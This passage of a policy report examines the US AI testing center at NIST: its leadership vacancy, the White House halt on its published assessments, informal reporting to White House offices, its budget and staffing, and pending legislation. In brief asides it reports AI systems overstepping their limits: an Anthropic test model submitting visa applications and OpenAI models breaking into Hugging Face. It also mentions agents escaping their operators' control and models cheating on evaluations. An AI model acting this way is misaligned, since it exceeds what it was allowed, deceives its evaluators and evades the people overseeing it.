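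In July the department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the center still had none, and the department had announced no appointment by early December. By then the center had gone four and a half months without a permanent director, longer than Fall had held the post.

### How the government fills the post

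The commerce secretary, or officials acting for the secretary, can choose the center's director without Senate confirmation, as Raimondo did with Kelly. In 2026 the department replaced Burns with Fall in less than a week, too little time for a Senate hearing and vote.

The director of NIST, by contrast, needs Senate confirmation, so the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 usually limits an acting director to 210 days in the job. In February 2025, Axios (2025) calculated that Burkhardt could serve as acting head of NIST until about August. But the act allows roughly 90 more days for posts that are vacant when a new president takes office, so the limit was probably closer to mid-November. Such a deadline gives a president some reason to make an appointment promptly, though it doesn't guarantee one.

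The act covers only posts that require a presidential appointment and Senate confirmation. The center's director is not one of them, so Raman can remain acting director for as long as the department likes. Even if the act did apply, its 210-day limit, counted from 20 July, would not expire until the middle of February 2027. His authority also depends little on the title, since the head of an agency can usually do a subordinate's work.

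This arrangement makes it quick to fill the post and to remove whoever holds it. There is no confirmation hearing where senators could ask a nominee whether the center would resume publishing, and no vote that would make it politically harder for the White House to remove someone after four days. The Senate is therefore not responsible for the current vacancy. The department found a director within days in April, but since July it has either failed to find one acceptable to both it and the White House or chosen not to fill the post.

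The department may not have chosen a director partly because the White House was planning to run the center more closely itself. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. The report did not name them or mention a new director. If the department expected to lose control of the center, it would have had little reason to hurry, and a good candidate would have wanted to know who they would report to.

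### What a vacancy changes in practice

When Raimondo appointed Kelly, the director was to run the institute and coordinate its work with NIST, the Commerce Department and other agencies. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was to lead the key technical programs, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The center's structure may have changed since, but under that division of work, a missing director would affect its dealings with the rest of government more than its testing of models.

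The clearest evidence concerns the approval of reports. Somebody at the center or at NIST was evidently able to approve publications, including urgent ones. The center and the British institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, three days after Fall resigned. The assessment of GLM-5.3, the practices for incidents with AI agents and the draft on uplift all followed under Raman. The practices also needed the agreement of the NSA and CISA.

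Agreements with developers also do not seem to depend heavily on the director. The center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, 12 days after the department selected Fall. Negotiations with three large companies usually take longer than that, so the center probably did most of the negotiating without an announced director. Raman can presumably sign for NIST now. A company might still want to know who will be in charge next year before it hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, but no developer has publicly raised this concern.

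The vacancy's effect on hiring is less certain. NIST was already asking its outside advisers in March how to speed up the recruitment of talented AI researchers, so the difficulty predates the current vacancy. The vacancy probably makes recruitment harder, because good researchers often choose a job partly for the person they will work for, and the center can't tell them who that will be. No figures show how many applicants it has lost for this reason.

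The lack of a full-time director probably hurts the center most in meetings elsewhere in government, where someone has to argue for its findings and its share of the work. An acting director who also runs NIST will have less time for this than a full-time one. In October a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leadership needed to be closer to the White House. The official did not blame the vacancy, and the problems may have had more to do with rivalry between offices.

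A full-time director had not solved this problem either. In June, while Fall was in charge, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described an argument about AI whose main figures included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Wiles had been receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. A permanent director would still head a small unit inside NIST, several ranks below these officials.

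The center did not speak publicly for itself even when it had a director. Fall was director the whole time that the Commerce Department had export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it imposed in June and lifted about two weeks later, as Mitchell reported. After the department imposed the controls, Anthropic announced that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public therefore learned of the center's opinion from the company it had tested, and could not check whether the company had described it fairly.

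### Whether the vacancy caused the silence

The director's post became vacant in July, too late to have caused the publication halt. The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, nearly seven weeks after the department selected Fall and six weeks before he resigned. The Associated Press mentioned the missing director and the missing research in the same opening sentence, which could lead readers to connect them.

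The center's longer record also suggests that it can publish without a director. In the 14 months between Kelly and Burns, one of its most productive periods, it evaluated DeepSeek and Kimi models, published its study of cheating, and issued guidance on benchmarks and statistics. Most of what it has published since the halt came out after Fall left.

The present vacancy came too late to cause the halt, but the center's leadership was already unstable. The halt came six weeks after the White House reportedly removed one director within days. His successor, Fall, was in a poor position to resist an instruction from the White House, particularly if he knew that his own appointment was temporary. There is no evidence that Fall objected to the halt, or that he agreed with it. Even a secure director might have had to comply, given Lutnick's reported invitation to Cairncross.

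The vacancy could also have prolonged the halt. After the White House completed its testing framework in August, someone could have argued that the reason for the pause had passed. A full-time director would have made that question a priority, while Raman had an entire agency to run. However, he outranks any director he might appoint. It is not known whether he tried to get the halt lifted, but if he tried and failed, a subordinate would probably have done no better.

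The center stopped publishing assessments of American models after Kelly's time as director. But she left two weeks after Trump returned to office, so the effect of losing her can't be separated from the effect of the new administration. The change of administration is the more likely explanation, because the center kept publishing reports on Chinese models, and a lack of leadership alone would not have stopped only the reports on American ones.

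The vacancy and the halt may have a common cause. The White House reportedly removed Burns in April, gave the order to stop publishing in June and by October was planning to bring senior staff under its own officials. If the administration wants to control the center's work directly, it has little need for a strong director and may not want the center to publish its own judgments of American companies. This explanation relies heavily on anonymous accounts. It would be much stronger if the department appointed a respected director and the assessments of American models still did not appear.

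## Who the center answers to

Formally, the center answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. In October and November 2026, news coverage described a second reporting line from the center's senior staff directly to the White House. No published order established this line, so its scope is hard to determine.

### The line on paper

NIST describes the center as "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director". Most NIST researchers instead work in one of its large laboratories, under a laboratory director who ranks below the NIST Director.

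That description is on a careers page that NIST created on 3 February 2026 and updated on 30 September. The page gives no start date for the arrangement and doesn't describe an earlier one, but two statements suggest that the arrangement predates the September update. In its June 2025 task list, the Commerce Department told the center to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner, so the center was presumably not part of that laboratory. When Chris Fall resigned in July 2026, the department said that Arvind Raman, as head of NIST, would "continue to oversee" the center. The direct line may go back to the institute's founding in 2023, though neither statement proves it.

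Federal law gives most of NIST's powers to the commerce secretary, who acts through the NIST director. Secretaries have often dealt with the center more directly. Gina Raimondo chose its first director. Howard Lutnick renamed it and made it industry's main contact in the government, and the center renegotiated its agreements with developers based on his directions.

The White House has also given the center work openly. According to NIST, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned it 17 tasks, ranging from measurement science to the analysis of foreign competition. Anyone can read that plan and ask what the center did about it. White House influence over the center is not new, but an informal arrangement is much harder for outsiders to examine.

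### What "independent" could mean

In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story that called the center "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but "independent" can mean several things. The center has no legal protection for its independence. It has a fair amount of autonomy in how it tests, but it is apparently closer to political offices than it was a year earlier.

Some agency leaders have legal protection against being dismissed simply because they displease the president. Congress gave members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fixed terms, for example, and let a president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. This protection has weakened, because Trump dismissed members of several such commissions in 2025 without citing any of those reasons. The center's director has no fixed term or comparable protection. Lutnick and Raman could not provide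 it, since only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test AI models, as the Brennan Center pointed out.

Scientific autonomy is the freedom to choose methods and report what the tests show, whatever a superior would prefer. The best evidence that the center has some autonomy is its reports on Chinese models. Some results showed those models performing well, such as DeepSeek V4's mathematics scores and GLM-5.2's hacking ability. The center published these results even though an administration that wanted only good news about American AI would not have welcomed them.

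This autonomy lets testers write what they like, but unlike university scientists, they need permission to publish it. The White House reportedly withdrew that permission in June. The Commerce Department has a scientific integrity policy, which is supposed to protect its researchers from political interference. But under an order on "gold standard science" that Trump signed in May 2025, the head of each agency chooses a senior appointee to handle alleged violations of the order's scientific standards. A researcher may therefore have to take a complaint about one political appointee to another.

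The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, is better protected than the center from officials with a stake in its results. It announces the dates of its jobs reports months ahead, and the president's advisers see the figures only shortly before everyone else, so they have little time to rework an unwelcome number. When Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner in August 2025 after a weak report, the report was already out. The center has no such timetable for its assessments, so an official can hold one up for months without missing a deadline.

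The UK AI Security Institute is no better protected by law. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers could tell it to stop publishing. It has still continued to report on American models. A government tester can evidently publish awkward results without legal independence, but only as long as its political superiors tolerate them.

### The request to report to the White House

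The Associated Press did not name the White House office that was to receive the center's informal reports.

Reuters gave a more specific account earlier, on 12 October, when it relayed a story by The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. If the Associated Press was describing the same arrangement, the office it left unnamed is probably Kratsios's or Cairncross's. But it may have meant something smaller, such as a request that the officials keep White House staff informed while staying at Commerce. Neither account names the three officials or confirms that anyone moved.

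The two reports are stronger evidence together than either is alone. The Associated Press relied on two former officials, who may have disliked what they heard. The Information relied on a White House official and a senior Commerce Department official. The White House official defended the plan as a way to fix poor coordination with Commerce, and someone who defends a plan is unlikely to have made it up. So it is fairly safe to believe that the White House wanted a direct line to the center's senior staff, but much less clear what it has done with one.

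If a White House office asked for a weekly call about the tests in progress, the center's work might change even if nobody signed anything or amended its mission. Staff might start with the models the office asked about most. The office might hear of a bad result before Raman or Lutnick did, and have time to prepare a response or ask for another round of tests. A tester who knew that a political aide would read the draft might soften a sentence without being asked.

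Such an arrangement would also affect what outsiders can find out later. A phone call may leave no record. If staff write a memo instead, the government may have stronger grounds to withhold it, because courts give more protection to documents that help a president's close advisers prepare their advice than to an agency's ordinary drafts.

The White House would still need the Commerce Department, because NIST signs the agreements with developers, employs the center's staff and pays for their work. A White House official who wants something that Raman opposes has to persuade Lutnick or the president. Lutnick may not be hard to persuade, since he reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross in the spring to co-manage the center. His consent would also make the arrangement easier to defend, because a secretary can take advice from other officials on how to run part of his department.

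If the White House bypasses the formal line, the most important loss is probably the chance for senior officials to object. Formal instructions go through Lutnick and Raman. The Senate confirmed both men, and congressional committees can question them. Either could refuse an instruction or insist on having it in writing. Someone lower down who gets a call from the White House is in a much weaker position to do the same.

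### The White House bodies and their powers

| Body | Head in early December 2026 | Power to command the center | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Jay Clayton, acting | none | coordinates cybersecurity policy and may receive informal reports from the center |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios | none | advises the president on science and may receive informal reports from the center |
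| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton, chair | none announced | will recommend AI policy to the president |

These bodies advise the president and coordinate departments that have their own chains of command. They influence the center because they speak for the president, who can give Lutnick orders.

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021. Its director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates digital policy across the government. Matishak (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, that the director, Cairncross, was leaving. Stephen Miller, by then the White House chief of staff, had reportedly pushed for his departure, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job, a reason unrelated to the center.

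Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was acting director for only a few days before Trump decided to nominate her for the permanent post. Starks (2026) explained in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* that a nominee cannot also serve as acting director. So Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over until the Senate confirms her, and Davies stayed on as a senior adviser.

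Cairncross was one of the officials who reportedly told the center to stop publishing model assessments. His departure gave the White House an easy opportunity to lift the halt, but there was no sign by early December that it had. His departure also makes the informal arrangement harder to follow. The center's officials now report to Clayton if they were reporting to Cairncross's office, but that part of the arrangement may have ended if they were reporting to him personally.

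Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy. Trump announced it on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period that runs until 12 February 2027.

The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense. The group warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

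Two of the Force's projects overlap with the center's work. One is a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which will cover:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- "model control and accountability"

The center tests models for cyber and biological risks, and the day after the meeting it published guidance on agents that escape their operators' control. It would be an obvious source of evidence for the council. If the report draws heavily on the center's unpublished tests, that will be a good sign that officials value its findings, but the public may still not see them.

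For the other project, Michael is to build a system that AI companies can use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The center's October guidance also recommends that companies notify the government of incidents. If they send those notices to Michael's system, the center could lose part of its role as industry's main contact even if its official mission doesn't change.

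The Commerce Department seems to have kept more of the testing than the June executive order suggested it would. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the department managed the government's voluntary reviews of AI models and, according to Curi's sources, had already used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Reuters also described the center as having a role in the framework for testing frontier models before release. Who the center reports to therefore matters more, because its findings could affect how the government treats a model about to go on sale.

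The officials who might use those findings disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Curi wrote that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, had privately encouraged some oversight. David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Evidence of a serious flaw in an American model would strengthen Bessent's case and weaken Michael's. Kupor told Curi that people in Washington have different views and "that's totally fine". That is reasonable for policy, but those views should not determine what a test is said to have found.

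Staff changes have since upset this balance. Wiles had coordinated the agencies that deal with AI for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, which described her as chief of staff in the past tense. Much of that role now seems to fall to Clayton. He became director of national intelligence only in August, and Trump has since also made him AI czar and then acting head of the cyber office, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026). The intelligence agencies he oversees include the NSA, which is building the classified tests of AI models. Clayton and Cairncross were supposed to co-lead a working group on the companies' voluntary safety accord, but Clayton now holds Cairncross's position as well as his own.

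Having one official in all these posts might help the center, because disputes between offices over who should test AI models held up its work in the spring, and Clayton can settle some of them himself. But the center can no longer appeal to one White House office against another. Raman and Clayton also hold five posts between them, so neither is likely to follow the center's work closely. In November, for example, Clayton was busy explaining a series of technology outages to Congress and on three Sunday television programs.

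### The Commerce bureau that can give orders

The Commerce Department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive goods and technology and has legal power that the center lacks. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the bureau can require a company to get a license before sending a controlled item abroad, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Its rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

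The bureau used these powers on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply while keeping the models online, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's citizenship, because blocking users in other countries would not have excluded the many foreign nationals living in the United States. This is presumably why it took both models offline for everyone.

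The executive order that Trump had signed ten days earlier does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the bureau had separate authority, so the administration could promise companies that the tests were voluntary and still cut off their foreign customers.

According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. A competitor's warning can be accurate, but the government has good reason to check it. CAISSI's recent tests could have helped, but it is not known whether the bureau asked for the results.

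Since Lutnick oversees both units, he could combine the center's knowledge with the bureau's power. Test results could then lead quickly to restrictions or prevent a needless shutdown. But a developer may be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if the results could reach a bureau that can cut off its customers.

The bureau's power may also make some companies more cooperative. A developer that refuses a test can still face restrictions based on a tip, and it would have no government result to cite in its defense. In June, Anthropic defended its safeguards by quoting the favorable opinion of the center's researchers. Such an opinion helps a company only if people believe the testers were free to reach a different one.

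### Whether closeness changes the findings

Critics told the Associated Press they worried that officials might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the tech industry. The publication halt and the lack of assessments devoted to American models are some evidence of muting, which means withholding findings, delaying them or playing them down. But the White House reportedly ordered the halt four months before anyone reported a plan to move the center's officials. The informal reporting line therefore cannot be the original cause, although it could make another halt easier to impose.

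No altered finding is documented, and neither the Associated Press nor The Information reported one. The mismatch between the center's two hacking scores for GLM-5.2 is not good evidence of an altered finding, because the model was far behind the American ones on either score. The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because most of the center's results are confidential and the public might not learn for years if someone changed a number in a private briefing.

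The worry has some basis in the Commerce Department's history. In September 2019, its weather and ocean agency, NOAA, issued an unsigned statement supporting Trump's claim that Hurricane Dorian had threatened Alabama and criticizing NOAA forecasters in Birmingham, who had told the public that the state was not at risk. An investigation later found that NOAA's acting head had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. Because the forecasts were public, anyone could see that the statement contradicted them, which would not be possible with an unpublished AI test.

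The Brennan Center raised a related concern about industry. Some AI developers had made sizable donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation, and Sacks helped delay the June executive order after leaving his White House post. This shows that well-connected people can influence AI policy, which is normal up to a point, but not that anyone has influenced a test. Political pressure could also work against a developer, since an administration in a dispute with Anthropic might want the center to exaggerate the faults of Anthropic's models.

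Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. A White House official might reply that experts achieve little if nobody with power listens to them. The center was several ranks below the president's advisers, and that did not protect it from the halt. Officials who work near those advisers would at least hear about a plan in time to argue against it.

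Britain's experience supports this reply. In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million, and its chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute, which has a much larger budget than the American center and publishes more. But Britain announced the taskforce's money and reporting line at the start, whereas the American center's closeness to the White House had brought it neither new money nor a published reporting line by early December.

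The case for keeping the center close to the White House would be much stronger if the White House asked Congress for a larger budget for the center, appointed a respected technical director and let the center publish assessments of American models again. Critics would have a stronger case if a tester resigned over a changed conclusion, or if an inspector general found that officials had rewritten a draft. Selective publication would also be a warning sign, particularly if critical reports appeared only on companies out of favor with the president.

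Joint tests with the British institute offer a more direct check. Each government has its own copy of the data, and an official in Washington cannot change the British copy. They jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, but they have published no joint test of an American model since 2024.

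## What Congress controls: money, staff and legal basis

The White House was able to stop the center's reports and ask for direct access to its staff partly because Congress has decided very little about the center. Congress sets the center's budget each year. It could also pass a law defining the center's duties, and its members can question the officials above the center by letter or at a hearing.

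### Where the $10 million comes from

The center gets its money from NIST's share of an annual spending law. President Trump signed the law for fiscal year 2026 on 23 January 2026, according to fedbudgetguy in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, and that fiscal year ended on 30 September. Congress's explanatory statement for the law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST $55 million for work on AI, including "up to $10,000,000" for the center.

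The Associated Press was therefore right about the size of the budget, but $10 million is a ceiling, so NIST could spend less on the center without going against the statement. Explanatory statements are generally not binding law, though agencies usually follow them because the same committees write the next year's budget. Even the full $10 million is only about half of one percent of the $1.85 billion that NIST received that year.

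Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a full-year budget. Congress passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally funds agencies at about the previous year's rate. It expires on 11 December, and the final amounts were still unsettled when Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reviewed the Senate's proposals. The center was probably still funded at its 2026 rate in early December.

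| Measure | Yearly amount for the center | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 spending law | up to $10 million | in force from January 2026 |
| House spending bill for 2027 | up to $15 million, including a grant program | committee approved it on 13 May 2026 |
| Senate spending bill for 2027 | no separate figure in the committee's summary | committee released the text on 12 November 2026 |
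| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million authorized, 2027 to 2032 | House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
| Amendment to that act | $100 million authorized | sponsor withdrew it |

The House figure of $15 million is a 50 percent increase, but in its report on the bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) told NIST to use part of the money for grants on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify a chip's location. The committee didn't specify how large the grants should be. If they totaled $5 million, the center would have no more for testing models than it had in 2026.

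The committee also wanted NIST to write a security framework for AI systems within 180 days of the law's passage, and mentioned the center as the channel for NIST's work in this area. It proposed cutting NIST as a whole by about 30 percent even as the center grew, which might make it harder for the center to borrow people and equipment from the rest of the agency. For comparison, the same report recommends $25 million for forensic science and up to $8 million for training first responders to fly drones.

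The Senate's plans for the center are less clear. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill with a long explanatory statement, where a figure for the center would normally appear. The committee's short summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives only a total of $1.1 billion for NIST, even less than the House's $1.3 billion.

Hardly anyone in the debate argues that $10 million is enough. Members of the U.S. House (2026) wrote to the leading appropriators in the spring to ask for "full resourcing" of NIST's work on AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Representative Jay Obernolte at a House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. IFP, a think tank, reviewed the tasks that the AI Action Plan gave the center and argued that assigning them would achieve little unless the center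 also got the means to carry them out.

Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the right amount may be $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount in June but withdrew it, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). His uncertainty is fair, since the center hasn't published what a good evaluation costs and nobody outside it can say.

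### The British comparison

The Associated Press reported that the center gets about one-eighth as much funding as the UK AI Security Institute. That comparison remains unconfirmed because the story did not give the British figure in pounds, the year it applied to or the exchange rate.

The implied British budget of $80 million is about £62 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. Any official annual figure between about £58 million and £65 million would support the story.

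The £100 million that the British government announced for its AI taskforce in 2023 was money to start the taskforce, not a yearly budget, so it is the wrong number to compare with the American center's budget. It comes to $130 million at the same exchange rate, which would make the American budget one-thirteenth of the British one.

Even if the ratio is correct, it compares a spending ceiling in one country with what may be a planned or actual budget in the other. The two bodies may also count different things. A budget that includes university research grants or computing costs will look larger than one that leaves them to another part of government. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole eight-to-one gap, so it is safer to say that Britain spends several times as much than to give an exact fraction.

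### How many people work there

NIST gives no headcount on the center's careers page and describes the teams only as "small". If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, the $10 million budget would pay for at most about 40 people, with nothing left for computers, contractors or travel. If a quarter of the money went on those things, it would pay for 30.

That estimate relies on an assumed cost, and the true number could be higher if other agencies lend staff or if NIST pays some of the center's staff from the remaining $45 million of its AI money. But the center would have to borrow a lot of staff to reach hundreds of people.

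The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center "has experienced departures", but gave no number or names. The departures on the public record are those of top officials, Elizabeth Kelly in 2025 and Collin Burns and Chris Fall in 2026. If the three senior officials whom the White House reportedly wanted have moved, that would be a serious loss, because three people are a tenth of a staff of 30 and senior staff are the hardest to replace.

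The center does not appear to be replacing anyone. On 19 November 2026 its careers page listed six teams (agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships), each marked "not hiring at this time". The only opening was for the applied systems team, which takes part in a research fellowship program that accepts applications in February and August.

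NIST gives no reason for the pause. A stopgap budget is a common reason to pause hiring, because managers who don't know next year's funding are wary of adding permanent salaries. The missing director is another possible reason. In March, NIST wanted to recruit AI researchers faster, so it probably didn't pause because the center has enough staff.

Hiring would be difficult even with more money. The center's staff must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models are foreign nationals, and the citizens among them can usually earn far more at the companies whose models they would test.

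### What this means for testing

A small staff does not necessarily limit how many models the center can test, because much of the work is automated. Ten attempts at the simulated company network from the Kimi K3 assessment, at up to 100 million tokens each, would use at most a billion tokens. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's list price, that would cost about $3,500 even if every token were billed at the higher output rate. The leading American models cost more, but a $10 million budget can cover a few such runs.

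People are the scarcer resource. Staff have to write new tasks before developers train on the old ones, search for ways around a model's safeguards, and check suspicious transcripts for cheating. Chemical and biological tests need specialists who can recognize a dangerous answer. Developers would also find these parts of an evaluation the hardest to predict, so they are a bad place to economize.

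If the five American developers with agreements each released four important models a year, the center would have 20 to test, in addition to any Chinese models. With 30 employees, it would have at most 1.5 person-years for each of the 20, and the same people also write guidance, brief other agencies and manage the agreements. That is enough time for a standard set of tests but little time for a thorough search for dangerous behavior.

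The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it can evidently work fairly quickly, but speed can make its assessments narrower, as happened with Kimi K3. If the center stops hiring while developers release models more often, it will probably still test most of the important ones, but less deeply.

More staff would also not lead to any more public reports while the publication halt lasts. Funding and the halt are separate problems, and Congress could solve either one alone.

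### No law creates the center

The Commerce Department set up the center in 2023 under NIST's general powers. No statute had established it by June 2026, when the House Science Committee voted on a bill to do so, and there is no sign that one has passed since. Federal law gives NIST duties on AI, and the 2026 spending statement names the center, but that mention neither creates the center nor sets its duties.

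In practice, a commerce secretary can rename the center, move it, change its tasks or close it without asking Congress. The department has already renamed it. If a statute established the center, an administration could still neglect it but would need another act of Congress to abolish it.

Obernolte's bill had advanced furthest by the summer. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, about two weeks after the first report of the publication halt. It would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST, the unit's fourth name. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (House Science Committee, 2026), as sent to the committee, would make much of the center's current work a legal duty. The center would have to evaluate frontier systems from the United States and adversary countries and set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, but it would get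 no power to regulate.

The bill requires the director to publish the standards, guidelines and best practices that the center helps to develop. Under a paragraph headed "Optional publication", the director "may" release evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". The bill would therefore have required publication of the guidance that the center kept issuing after June, but not of the assessments that the White House had just halted.

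Writing the decision on whether to publish into law would still help the center a little. The bill gives that decision specifically to the director, so a director who wanted to publish could point to the statute and ask what authority a White House official had to refuse. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. A director who expected to lose the job over a report could decide that releasing it was not "appropriate".

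Another clause would bar the release of information that a developer gives the center for its work unless the developer consents, and would exempt that information from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. This clearly protects a company's code and documents. It is debatable whether it also protects test scores, which the center produces itself but only with access that the developer provides. A company unhappy with its results would have reason to argue that it does, and that reading would give each American developer a veto over reports on its own models. Reports on Chinese open-weight models would be unaffected, because the center can download those models without the developers' help.

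The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company's related activity. Developers may share more if they know it can't be used against them. But without other evidence, a state regulator could not act on a danger the center learned about from the company.

Several provisions bear on the troubles of 2026:

- The secretary would have to appoint a director within three months of the bill becoming law. The bill sets no deadline for filling later vacancies.
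- The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and could send findings straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This would create openly some of the closeness to the White House that officials reportedly sought by informal request.
- The secretary would report to two congressional committees each year on the center's budget, its staffing gaps and any new AI capabilities that could affect national security.
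- The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns.

The annual report may be the most useful of these for outsiders, because it would give Congress regular information on money and staff. The bill does not specify whether the report would be public. Obernolte also tried to remove the 15-expert limit, but withdrew that amendment too because he did not yet know what the number should be. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, supported more funding and promised to work on the figure before the bill went further.

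The $20 million in the bill is an authorization, which sets the amount that Congress may later provide. Appropriators would still have to provide the money, and the House committee's proposal for 2027 is $5 million lower. The bill authorizes money through fiscal year 2032, but the section would expire five years after enactment. If it became law in December 2026, the center's legal basis would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last year of authorized funding.

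Broader bills would also deal with the center. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) has a section on it, alongside rules on transparency, outside audits and whistleblowers. Obernolte was developing the package with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Roll Call reported that it would also override many state AI laws. That makes it much harder to pass than a bill about the center alone, since states with their own AI laws will want to keep them.

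The first subtitle of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is about the center and sits in a part of the bill on voluntary standards and evaluation tools. In August, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and hoped for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

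Congress could deal with the publication halt through a short requirement. For example, it could direct the center to publish a summary of every evaluation within 90 days of a model's release, leaving out classified details and working attacks, and to inform the relevant committees whenever it withheld one. The House appropriators' report already takes this approach to guidance, directing NIST to publish advice on the security of open-source AI models within 180 days, but it has no similar instruction for the center's test results.

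### The letters of 2026

On 26 June, 17 days after The Wall Street Journal's story, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about why the center had stopped releasing reports. This was earlier than the Associated Press reported when it wrote that Congress "started asking" about the halt in August.

Budd (2026) addressed the letter to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick received only a copy, as did the Treasury and homeland security secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the head of the NSA. The choice of addressees suggests that Budd thought the decision lay with the White House and not with the Commerce Department, which runs the center.

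Budd's tone was friendly. He supported the administration's effort to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but wanted the center to work alongside the agency. He pointed to the center's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the two officials to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

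Those last words give the White House a lot of discretion. Budd set no deadline and did not directly ask who had given the order or what it covered, so the officials could ignore the letter without refusing to answer a question. His objection still matters because he belongs to the president's party. The case for publication did not begin as a Democratic complaint, and Budd made it in terms of competition with China, which the administration cares about.

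Two letters followed in August. Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote on 3 August to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York led the group, which asked for the administration's "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, also signed. His office's summary, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), criticizes unpredictable decisions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and opaque standards for judging whether a model is a security risk. The letter was mainly about how the government decides to restrict a model rather than why the center's reports had stopped.

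Representative Ro Khanna's 13 August letter to Lutnick better fits the Associated Press's description. In it, the California Democrat asked about the missing director and the blocked assessments. He was particularly concerned that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

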